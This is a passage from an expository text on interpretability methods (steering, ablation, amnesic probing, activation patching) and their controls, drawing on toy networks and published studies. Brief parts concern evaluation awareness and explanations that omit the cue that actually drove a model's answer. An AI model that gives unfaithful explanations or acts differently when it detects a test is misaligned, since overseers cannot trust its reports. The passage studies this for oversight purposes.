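Σ describes how the activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how much of that variation to ignore. In the earlier example, if the noise has a variance of 1, the formula weights u1 and u2 in the ratio (1 + λ) to −1. When λ is close to 0, this is the probe u1 − u2. When λ is 1, it is 2·u1 − u2, and when λ is very large, almost all the weight is on u1, as in the difference of means.

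Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In all six cases, the best detector was closer to the probe's end of the series, and the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means. The same held in 59 of 60 combinations when they repeated the comparison across layers. The best detectors had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

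The gap depended on the concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well. A probe's weights are therefore a reasonable first guess for steering, but a poor result may reflect the choice of direction more than the concept.

Steering can also work where decoding fails. Function vectors are directions that make a model carry out a task, such as naming the category a word belongs to. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes function vectors that steer with over 90% accuracy even though the model's own output step can't read the answer from the activations. A small neural network used as a probe could read the answer in five of the ten cases tested, so in those five the information was present in a form that the output step missed.

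### When steering has no effect

Unlike a drug, a steering direction always reaches its target, because the researcher adds it to the activations directly. But later layers may not respond to the change. Steering can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer or strength.

Steering sometimes fails because it moves activations in a straight line. *Curveball Steering* (2026) compared ordinary steering with a method that moves them along a curve. In one of its two models, ordinary steering changed the probability of choosing the target behaviour by at most 2.9 percentage points, while the curved method raised it by 93.4 points for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and by 14.9 points for seeking power. Someone who had tried only ordinary steering might have concluded that the layer had no influence on corrigibility. In the other model, ordinary steering worked slightly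 better for corrigibility, so neither method is a safe default.

Researchers can partly predict these failures. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored 24 concepts by how easily the model's own output step could read them from the activations. The continent concept scored up to 0.70, and steering raised its probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Parity concepts, such as whether a number is odd or even, scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed their probability by less than 0.01. Parity may still affect the model's answers through later steps that adding a direction does not imitate.

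If the goal is to fix a model rather than understand it, a steering failure is informative whatever its cause. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports errors by medical language models that a probe could detect but that adding a fixed direction could not correct.

### Steering as a tool compound

A steering direction resembles a tool compound, a molecule that biologists use to find out what a protein does. Both may act on more than their intended target, as OTS964 did. Steering has this problem partly because the difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. If the refusals are shorter and more formal than the other responses, the direction will also include some brevity and formality.

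A simple control is to steer with a random direction that disturbs the model as much as the chosen one. Sadeghi and Becker did this when they steered three models towards admitting ignorance on factual questions. They measured the share of wrong answers that turned into "I don't know", counting only wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently when asked again. The chosen direction raised this share by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for the random direction. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the chosen direction.

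Compared with the same control, steering did not clearly help the models recall what they know. The test used questions that a model first got wrong but answered correctly at least once in five further attempts, which suggests that it had some access to the fact. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these errors in the three models. The random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, since any small push can change an answer that was nearly tied. With only 33 to 71 such questions per model, the difference between the two sets of figures is not meaningful.

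A random direction is still a fairly lenient control, because it isn't built from the texts used to make the real one. A direction built from the same texts with scrambled labels is a closer match. This is especially important when steering is part of a safety test, for example to suppress a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. If the model then behaves worse, the developer needs to know whether it has stopped recognising the test or whether steering that strongly would have changed its behaviour regardless of the direction.

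## Ablation: removing a component, and what to compare it with

Steering made h3 look like the most important unit in the toy network, although h3 is always 0 in normal use. Ablation avoids this mistake. It tests whether a component is necessary by removing its contribution or replacing it with an uninformative value. Setting h3 to 0 changes nothing because it is already 0. Setting h2 to 0 also changes nothing, but setting h1 to 0 makes every output 0.

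Removing a component from a real network may do general damage that looks like a specific effect, or other components may make up for the loss and hide a real effect.

### Four ways to remove a component

Every ablation replaces the component's output with another value, because later layers still require an input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common choices of replacement value. In the table, A(x) is the component's value on input x, and M(x, a) is the network's output on x with the component set to a.

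| Ablation | Output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | M(x, 0) | What happens if the component outputs nothing? |
| Mean | M(x, average of A over reference inputs) | What happens if the component loses everything that varies between those inputs? |
| Resample | M(x, A(x′)), with x′ drawn at random | What happens if the component responds to a different input? |
| Optimal | M(x, a*) | How well could the network do without information from the component? |

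The constant a* is the one that keeps the outputs closest to those of the intact network:

a* = the a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

L measures the difference between two outputs. No formula gives a* in a large network, so researchers search for it numerically. The benchmark *MIB* (2025), for example, starts from the mean and improves the estimate step by step.

The choice of ablation method can greatly change the measured effect. Suppose we change the toy network so that h1 = x + 3 and y = h1 − 3, which leaves the output equal to x. If both inputs are equally common, the average squared error after removing h1 is 10 with zero ablation, 2 with resample ablation and 1 with mean or optimal ablation. Zero ablation produces the largest error because it also removes the constant 3, which the rest of the network relies on. Resample ablation gives the right answer half the time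 and the opposite answer the other half.

Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". They designed optimal ablation to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. They tested it on indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which GPT-2 Small should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. On this evidence, most of the damage in a typical ablation experiment comes from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

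Optimal ablation does the least damage of the four by definition, so its low figures alone don't make it the best measure. But it also agreed most closely with a more laborious method, which replaces each activation with its value when the names in the sentence are changed. Its rank correlation with that method was 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

### How the method changes a circuit's score

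Researchers also use ablation to test sufficiency, by removing everything outside a proposed circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. For indirect object identification, the usual measure is the difference between the model's logits for the right and wrong names. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the best-known circuit for this task, reported that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

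Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods, and some gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Scores rose when they cut individual connections instead of removing whole components. Scores fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification.

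Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the score. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's margin is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the full model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gave the lower score in their case too.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network whose weights implement a known program for computing what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in it carries only each character's position. Resample ablation leaves that information intact, because the positions are the same in every input, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, and the program fails. Whether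 the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking position is part of the task.

Later work has found that the choice of replacement value can also determine whether an effect appears at all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a small advantage for circuits tested on the same band of inputs used to find them. The advantage was statistically significant in every model with resample ablation and in none with mean ablation, and it vanished with zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, which is a sensible precaution. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often leave the replacement value, the output measure and the reference inputs implicit. A circuit's score is hard to interpret unless the paper reports all three.

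### When other components make up for the loss

A fourth unit gives the original toy network a backup:

h4 = x if h1 = 0, and otherwise h4 = 0

y = h1 + 2·h3 + h4

| Intervention | Output when x = +1 |
|---|---|
| None | +1 |
| Set h1 to 0 | +1 |
| Set h4 to 0 | +1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 |
| Set h1 to −1, its value on the other input | −1 |

In the intact network, h1 alone produces the output, yet setting it to 0 doesn't change the output. Mean and optimal ablation also miss h1's role, because both set it to 0. Resample ablation detects h1's role because it sets h1 to −1 half the time, and h4 stays off when h1 is −1.

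*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar toy model to explain results from a language model with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers removed one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens), a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Other layers that normally lowered the answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the score.

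Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect after removing single attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer. They measured

self-repair = (change in the right token's score) − (change in the head's own contribution to it)

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

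Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a side effect of the ablation. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller overall, so the model's rescaling step amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation because it can change the size of the activations most. They add that incomplete repair is less of a problem for finding circuits, because the most important heads still stand out even when repair reduces their measured effect.

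The indirect object circuit is an exception. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing its three main heads lowers the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, a necessity score of 0.11, because eight backup heads compensate. Gong and colleagues prove that no measurement of single components in the intact network can distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component, just as h4 looks no different from a unit that does nothing.

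Their solution is to measure each head's ablation effect twice, before and after removing the main heads, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. In the toy network, the effect of removing h4 grows from 0 to 1 once h1 is gone, while the effect of removing h2 stays at 0. In GPT-2 Small, this ranking identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, and the AUC fell to 0.40, so damage alone did not reveal the backups.

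Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many of these components are counterweights that oppose the main component all the time, so "backup" may be the wrong word for some of them. If a unit always outputs −0.7·h1, removing h1 also removes the opposition, and the output changes by 0.3·h1 instead of h1 even though no other component has switched on.

Removing the signal gradually can distinguish a switch from a counterweight, since a switch should respond suddenly and a counterweight in proportion to the amount removed. Ahmad and colleagues did this in four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded measurably, and 52 of those responded as counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three removal strengths predicted the response at two others fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model), which is hard to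 reconcile with sudden switches. But the team had chosen directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads that normally suppress the answer accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the indirect object circuit. Researchers looking for compensating components can find heads like these in the intact network, because they already have an effect there, whereas a dormant backup has an effect only after another component is removed.

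### The comparison with gene knockout

Geneticists have the same difficulty when they disable a gene. Related genes may become more active, or a near-duplicate may already do the same job, so an animal without the gene can look healthy even though the gene matters in normal animals. Geneticists often respond by knocking out both the gene and its likely substitute, much as Gong and colleagues remove a second head after the first.

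The causes of compensation are different, though. An embryo has time to adjust the activity of its genes, while a network compensates within a single run, with its weights fixed. Wang and colleagues had suggested that networks learn to compensate from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model compensated even though it had never trained with dropout.

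Knockouts can also do general damage, so Lin and colleagues included cuts at harmless stretches of DNA for comparison. An ablation needs an equivalent control.

### Amnesic probing

Removing a whole component removes every kind of information it carries. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead removed one property at a time from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a probe for the property and erased its direction v, scaled to length 1:

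h → h − (h·v)v

Here h·v is how far the activations h extend along v. They then trained another probe on what was left, erased its direction too, and repeated this until no such probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Yet erasing this information from BERT's final layer slightly raised its word prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. In that layer, the information behaves like h2. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it.

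Erasing grammatical information did far more harm, but it also meant erasing many more directions. "Amnesic Probing" erased 738 directions from activations of only 768 numbers to remove a word's syntactic role, such as subject or object. Almost any edit that large would ruin the predictions, so the paper compared it with erasing the same number of random directions.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and also tried mean projection. This method erases only one direction per label, the difference between that label's average activations and the average for the rest. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which is 94.1% before any erasure.

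| Directions erased | Syntactic role | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study: property | 7.1% | 12.3% | 61.9% |
| Original study: random | 12.3% | 56.5% | 89.7% |
| Repeat: property | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Repeat: random | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection: property | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Mean projection: random | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |

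In the repeat, random erasure did more damage than targeted erasure for two of the three properties, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT used those two. Mean projection did give such evidence, but the effects were much smaller. For detailed part of speech, the drop shrank from about 80 points to 29, so most of the original drop was general damage.

Both studies added a second control, which gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains its output step. If the erasure removed only the property, this should restore performance. After mean projection, accuracy returned to about 97% for all three properties. In the original study it returned to only 74% for syntactic role, a sign that the erasure had also removed other information.

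Even the mean-projection comparison isn't fully matched. Differences between averages tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot, while a random direction usually captures little of the variation. Erasing 45 difference directions therefore probably removes more of the activation than erasing 45 random ones.

### Fitting a control direction to scrambled labels

Eftekharizadeh (2026) built controls for this problem in *What Would Falsify It?* and applied them to a case with a known cause. Each multiple-choice question began with a cue, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. With the cue, three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Their explanations mentioned the cue in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. The experiment tested whether the computation that produced the explanations used the cue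 anyway.

To find a direction for the cue, Eftekharizadeh recorded activations at the end of each question, once with the cue naming one wrong option and once with it naming another. Subtracting the two cancels whatever is specific to the question. Eftekharizadeh then used a simple model to estimate how each option letter shifts the activations. The direction v for swapping two letters is the difference between their estimated shifts. In Llama-3.2-3B, these estimates explained 95% of the variation (R²) on questions left out of the fitting.

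The first intervention, erasure, removed the activations' component along v, as in amnesic probing. The second, interchange, replaced that component with its value when the cue named the other option. The answer stayed the same throughout, so only the explanation could change. The outcome was the shift in the probabilities for the explanation's first word, scaled so that 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself.

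Erasure had its largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, but that effect was only 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. It was still clearly above zero (95% confidence interval 0.0022 to 0.0035). The table compares this effect with two control directions, each drawn three times.

| Direction erased | Effect | Size of edit relative to the cue's |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | 0.0028 | 1 |
| Random, matched to the geometry of the activations | −0.0010, −0.0003, −0.0007 | about 1.9 |
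| Fitted to scrambled labels | 0.0018, 0.0022, 0.0017 | 0.83–1.04 |

The geometry-matched direction is random but more likely to point where activations vary most. The cue direction had a larger effect than this control in all three draws, and many papers would have ended their tests with that comparison. For the other control, Eftekharizadeh shuffled the option letters separately for each question and repeated the fitting procedure. The resulting direction contains no information about which option the cue named, but it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

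A likely reason is that both directions come from the same set of differences. Those differences include everything that changes when the cue names another option, so a direction built from them may disturb the explanation even if its labels are meaningless.

The cue direction failed the test set in advance, which required the control's share of the effect, including its margin of error, to be below 50%. The cue direction still beat the scrambled one by a statistically significant margin in two of the three draws, which leaves a possible specific effect about 0.1% as large as that of a real change of cue. The scrambling also changed which pairs of options appeared together in the fitting data, so the control is strict but not perfect.

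The same reasoning applies to evidence from copying activations between runs. Copying them from the answering run into the explaining run moved the outcome by 0.194 when both runs had the same cue and by 0.189 when the cues differed. Misaligned tokens explained the movement. After Eftekharizadeh corrected the alignment, the difference between the same-cue and different-cue results was still indistinguishable from zero.

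### Checking the size of the edit

Directions of the same length can produce edits of different sizes. If the activations are (3, 1), erasing the first axis removes 3 and erasing the second removes 1, although both axes have length 1. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of each intervention's edits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled direction's edits were about as large as the cue's, so a difference in size does not explain why the scrambled direction reproduced so much of the effect.

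The check mattered more for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which passed the preset rule for interchange but not for erasure. Its interchange effect was 0.00047, and the scrambled direction reproduced only 16% to 23% of it. But the cue's edit was almost three times as large as the scrambled direction's and about twelve times as large as the geometry-matched one's. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, a scrambled edit as large as the cue's would reproduce roughly 40% to 65% of the effect. That range includes the 50% limit even before allowing for the margin of error, so the pass is weak evidence.

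The pass could have another cause. Changing the cue also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model is explaining, and the model's explanation might depend on that agreement rather than on which option the expert named. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass along with both problems and leaves the rule unchanged.

### Why a failed test means "not established"

The cue may affect the explanations despite these failures. The interventions changed one direction at one token, in an early layer chosen because the cue was easiest to read there. The model may use the cue elsewhere. The cue may also affect the explanations through a combination of activations that no single direction captures.

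The model may also have a backup route. The cue sentence is still in the prompt when the model writes its explanation, so later tokens can read it without using the edited activations. Erasing the cue at one position could then have as little effect as setting h1 to 0 when h4 is available.

A test that finds no effect is stronger evidence when a positive control, like the one Lin and colleagues used, shows that the method can detect an effect of the expected size. Eftekharizadeh confirmed that the intervention worked by making a deliberately large edit at the same position, which changed the explanation. But that doesn't show that the experiment's much smaller edits could have revealed a real use of the cue, so "not established" is the right verdict.

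## Patching: swapping in values from another input

Resample ablation gives a component the value it took on a random input. Patching takes the value from an input chosen to differ from the original in one known respect, so the researcher can predict how the output should change.

### One swap, step by step

In the indirect object task, a suitable pair of inputs is:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
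- Altered: "When Mary and John went out, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before it converts scores into probabilities. Let m be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Makelov and colleagues report that in GPT-2 Small the right name's logit is higher by about 3.5 on average, which makes that name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Suppose m is 3.5 on the clean input and −3.5 on the altered one.

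The researcher runs the clean input and saves its activations. They then run the altered input, replace one component's value with the saved clean value, and let the later layers compute as usual. If m rises from −3.5 to 0.7, the normalised recovery score is

recovery = (m patched − m altered) / (m clean − m altered) = (0.7 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.6

A score of 0 means the swap did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Here the model switches its answer to Mary at any score above 0.5.

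Some swaps score 1 whatever the network has learned. Replacing a whole layer at every token must reproduce the clean output, because everything afterwards runs on clean values. Scores can also exceed 1, because a mixture of two runs can push the output further than either run does. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) swapped the activations at two words of a film review in the small model Pythia-410m and recovered about 120% of the effect of changing the whole input.

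The choice of input pair also limits what patching can find. A component that detects that the next word should be a name has nearly the same value in both runs, so swapping it changes little even if the model needs it. *MIB* therefore fixes the altered version of every example so that all methods are tested on the same pairs.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The example above restores a behaviour by putting a clean value into the altered run. Researchers can also break the behaviour by putting an altered value into the clean run. The two experiments can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B both carry the information needed to answer "Mary".

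| How the network uses A and B | Restore A alone | Break A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | full recovery | no loss |
| It needs both | no recovery | full loss |

Restoring is closer to a test of sufficiency and breaking to a test of necessity. Neither is a pure test, because the rest of the network is still processing the other sentence, which may favour the other name. A paper that reports only one of the two experiments can miss A.

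### Following a signal along one connection

Swapping a component's output affects every later component that reads it. Path patching swaps the value on one connection, so only the chosen receiver gets the new value.

In the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the indirect object task, some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to ignore. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, use this signal to select the name they copy. To test the connection, a researcher computes what the name movers would receive if only the earlier heads had their altered values. They then run the clean sentence, changing only that input to the name movers. If the answer changes about as much as it did when the earlier heads' whole output changed, most of those heads' effect on the answer passes through the name movers.

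### Testing a proposed algorithm

An interchange intervention is a patch whose effect the researcher predicts from a proposed algorithm. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, such as "find out whether the repeated name came first or second, then answer with the name in the other position". They then replace the value of a variable in the algorithm with its value from another input, do the same to the activations thought to represent that variable, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's.

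The new value for the clean sentence can also come from the source sentence "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to". The right answer to both sentences is Mary, but the repeated name comes second in the clean sentence and first in the source. If the algorithm receives "first" while processing the clean sentence, it picks the second name and outputs John. A component that merely carried the answer from one run to the other would produce Mary, so it would fail this test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

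The researcher still has to know which activations correspond to the variable. Distributed alignment search learns this from examples. In its simplest form it looks for a single direction v of length 1 and swaps only the activations' component along it:

h → h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

Here h is the list of activations in the run being changed and h_source is the list from the other input. Training adjusts v until the patched outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The method can find variables spread over many units. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recall a small network that carried out a simple symbolic computation exactly, though they could see this only by looking at combinations of units.

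Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis at once. The researcher states which components matter and what each depends on, then replaces each activation with its value on another input, chosen at random from those that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. In the toy network, the hypothesis that only h1 matters passes, because random values of h2 leave y unchanged. The hypothesis that only h2 matters fails, because h1 then takes random values and y is wrong half the time. Passing is strong evidence only if the hypothesis is specific. A hypothesis that every component depends on the entire input permits no replacements, so it always passes.

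### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Patching h3 in the toy network does nothing, unlike steering with it, because h3 is 0 on every input. The main advantage of patching whole components over pushing them by an arbitrary amount is that each component only takes values it takes in normal use.

The combination of values can still be new. In the toy network, the only natural values of (h1, h2, h3) are (−1, −1, 0) and (+1, +1, 0). Patching h1 alone from x = +1 into x = −1 gives (+1, −1, 0), which no input produces.

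Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching almost unavoidably produces activations outside the network's natural distribution. Suppose that a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. With enough swaps, patching produces points outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, moved activations away from their natural distribution in real models.

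Moving activations outside their natural range is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers. The state (+1, −1, 0) is unnatural only because h1 and h2 differ, and y does not depend on h2. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in a way the experiment does not measure. They stress that the harm depends on the claim, since a change that does not affect the output can still mislead someone studying the layers in between. As a partial remedy, they added a penalty for unnatural activations when training distributed alignment search. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy.

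### A direction that works but is not used

Patching part of a component is riskier, because a direction can mix units with different roles. A mixture of h2 and h3 caused the same problem for steering. The table shows the toy network at x = −1 with values swapped in from x = +1.

| What the researcher swaps | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| h1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
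| h2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| h3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| h2 and h3, both in full | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| The direction (h2 + h3)/√2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| The direction (h2 − h3)/√2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

Patching along (h2 + h3)/√2 flips the output from −1 to +1, exactly as patching h1 does, although neither h2 nor h3 normally drives the output. The activations' component along this direction is −1/√2 in one run and +1/√2 in the other, and the difference comes entirely from h2. The swap adds this difference, √2, along the direction, which raises both h2 and h3 by 1. Only the change in h3 affects the output.

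This direction would also pass causal scrubbing, because y does not change when the direction keeps its value and everything else comes from the other input. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. h1 and (h2 + h3)/√2 are in the same class until someone swaps h2 and h3 in full. That swap has no effect, so x does not normally reach the output through any direction within those two units.

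### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the two names. They trained one direction in an MLP layer, which has the compression step described earlier, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A successful patch makes the model answer with the repeated name. The first column of figures shows how much of the original logit difference the patch removed. A figure of 100% means the two names are tied, and a negative figure means the model became more confident in the correct name.

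| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction has a sizeable effect, but patching the whole layer does not shift the output in the intended way. Removing the part of the MLP direction that later layers ignore also eliminates most of its effect, while the residual direction keeps almost all of its effect under the same test. The residual direction is also similar to the one the name movers are most sensitive to (a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual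 direction is faithful to the model's computation and the MLP direction is an illusion.

Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as ordinary facts about the network's geometry. They also argue that good directions can fail the test. When they applied it to h1 in the toy network, removing the part that the output does not depend on left only 20% of the effect.

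The toy network is a poor test case for this question. By the same calculation, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h1 does. Wu and colleagues add that Makelov's code rescales the remaining part to length 1 before patching, which they say would make h1 fail by more. Working through the calculation gives the opposite result, because with rescaling both directions keep all of their effect. The toy network has only one output, so removing what that output ignores leaves every direction along the same line. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the next step reads hundreds of directions.

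Wu and colleagues' objection to the size of the effect is stronger. The MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they read as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half while the probability of the right name slips only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true when the model is almost undecided, but GPT-2 starts from an average difference of about 3.5. A 46.7% fall from there takes the odds on the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is too large a change to dismiss.

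Makelov and colleagues also report illusory directions for factual recall, where a patch can, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may work only for that pair and supports only the algorithm "return the answer from the other input". This is a good reason to discount the factual experiments, but it doesn't apply to the name experiments, which were tested on sentences with new names, objects and templates.

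Neither side thinks the MLP layer carries the name order. The remaining question is whether the layer might contain two real signals that cancel, as (h2 + h3)/√2 and (h2 − h3)/√2 do in the table. Makelov and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but they think it unlikely because exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. The second reason is more convincing, because if a direction works just as well in a layer that has learned nothing, its success is not evidence of what the layer learned.

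### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz turned the comparison with the whole component into a general check. They prove that if you split a set of activations into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction add up to approximately the effect of patching them all. In the toy network the match is exact. Patching h1 changes y by 2, patching (h2 + h3)/√2 changes it by 2, and patching (h2 − h3)/√2 changes it by −2, which adds up to 2, the effect of swapping all three units. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, and a search that rewards large effects will tend to find such parts.

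Tanyel and Ayvaz compared distributed alignment search, which swaps only a learned direction, with swapping the whole state in six models with up to a billion parameters. Distributed alignment search had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one film review, swapping the whole state at a verb had 9% of the effect of changing the whole input, while swapping the learned direction had 86%. Much of the excess arose because the direction made later tokens attend more to the patched token. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the excess, but whole-state swaps kept 90% of their effect.

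When they trained directions to match the whole-state effect instead, the excess mostly vanished. This is weak evidence on its own, since a direction trained to match a value should come close to it. But the difference of means, which isn't trained on the output, also came close. Its total effect was 0.88 times the whole-state effect, excluding the indirect object task. The excess therefore seems to come from the search rather than the network.

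Patching a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole, even when the direction is the right one. The residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole. The excess shows only that a larger effect is not stronger evidence. Comparing the two effects can also miss an illusion if the researcher defines the whole too broadly. The effect of patching (h2 + h3)/√2 is clearly out of line with that of patching h2 and h3 alone, but it looks normal when compared with patching all three units.

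### Alignments that do the network's work

Distributed alignment search usually allows only linear combinations of activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this limit, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The two most important are that each layer must preserve all the information in the input, and that for every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations must produce it. A sufficiently flexible alignment can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and substitute activations that make the network give that answer.

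Sutter and colleagues tested whether such an alignment can be learned from limited data, which the theorem does not show. They used small Pythia models and an algorithm for the indirect object task. With a non-linear alignment, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on held-out sentences in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear alignments came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

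Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with large probes, which could learn almost any labelling. Restricting the search to linear alignments helps, but Makelov's experiment with a random MLP layer shows that even a single direction can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing. Anyone who reports a learned alignment should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy of the network.

### What a benchmark can settle

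*MIB* compares patching-based methods on four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. One part of the benchmark scores a circuit by keeping the values inside it, replacing those outside it, and applying the recovery formula to the result. Since larger circuits usually recover more, *MIB* repeats this at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them.

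It then reports two scores. The average recovery is high for circuits that perform the task well, and the average distance from a recovery of 1 is low for circuits that behave like the full model. A circuit with a recovery of 1.4 improves the first score and worsens the second. Such a circuit has probably left out components that normally suppress the answer. The distinction is useful because recovery can exceed 100%, as it did in some of Miller's earlier results.

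The other part of *MIB* scores methods for finding variables. Distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual units. The lead of distributed alignment search is partly built in, because it is trained to make the patched output match the algorithm's prediction, which is mostly what the benchmark measures. The weak result for sparse autoencoders is harder to dismiss, since individual units had no training. *MIB* also keeps a private test set, with new names and objects for the indirect object task. This guards against memorisation but not against dormant pathways, which can work just as well with new names.

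*MIB* also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect object task. Because the circuit is known, researchers can check directly whether a method finds the right connections, which they can't determine from a recovery score.

### The parallel with Mendelian randomisation

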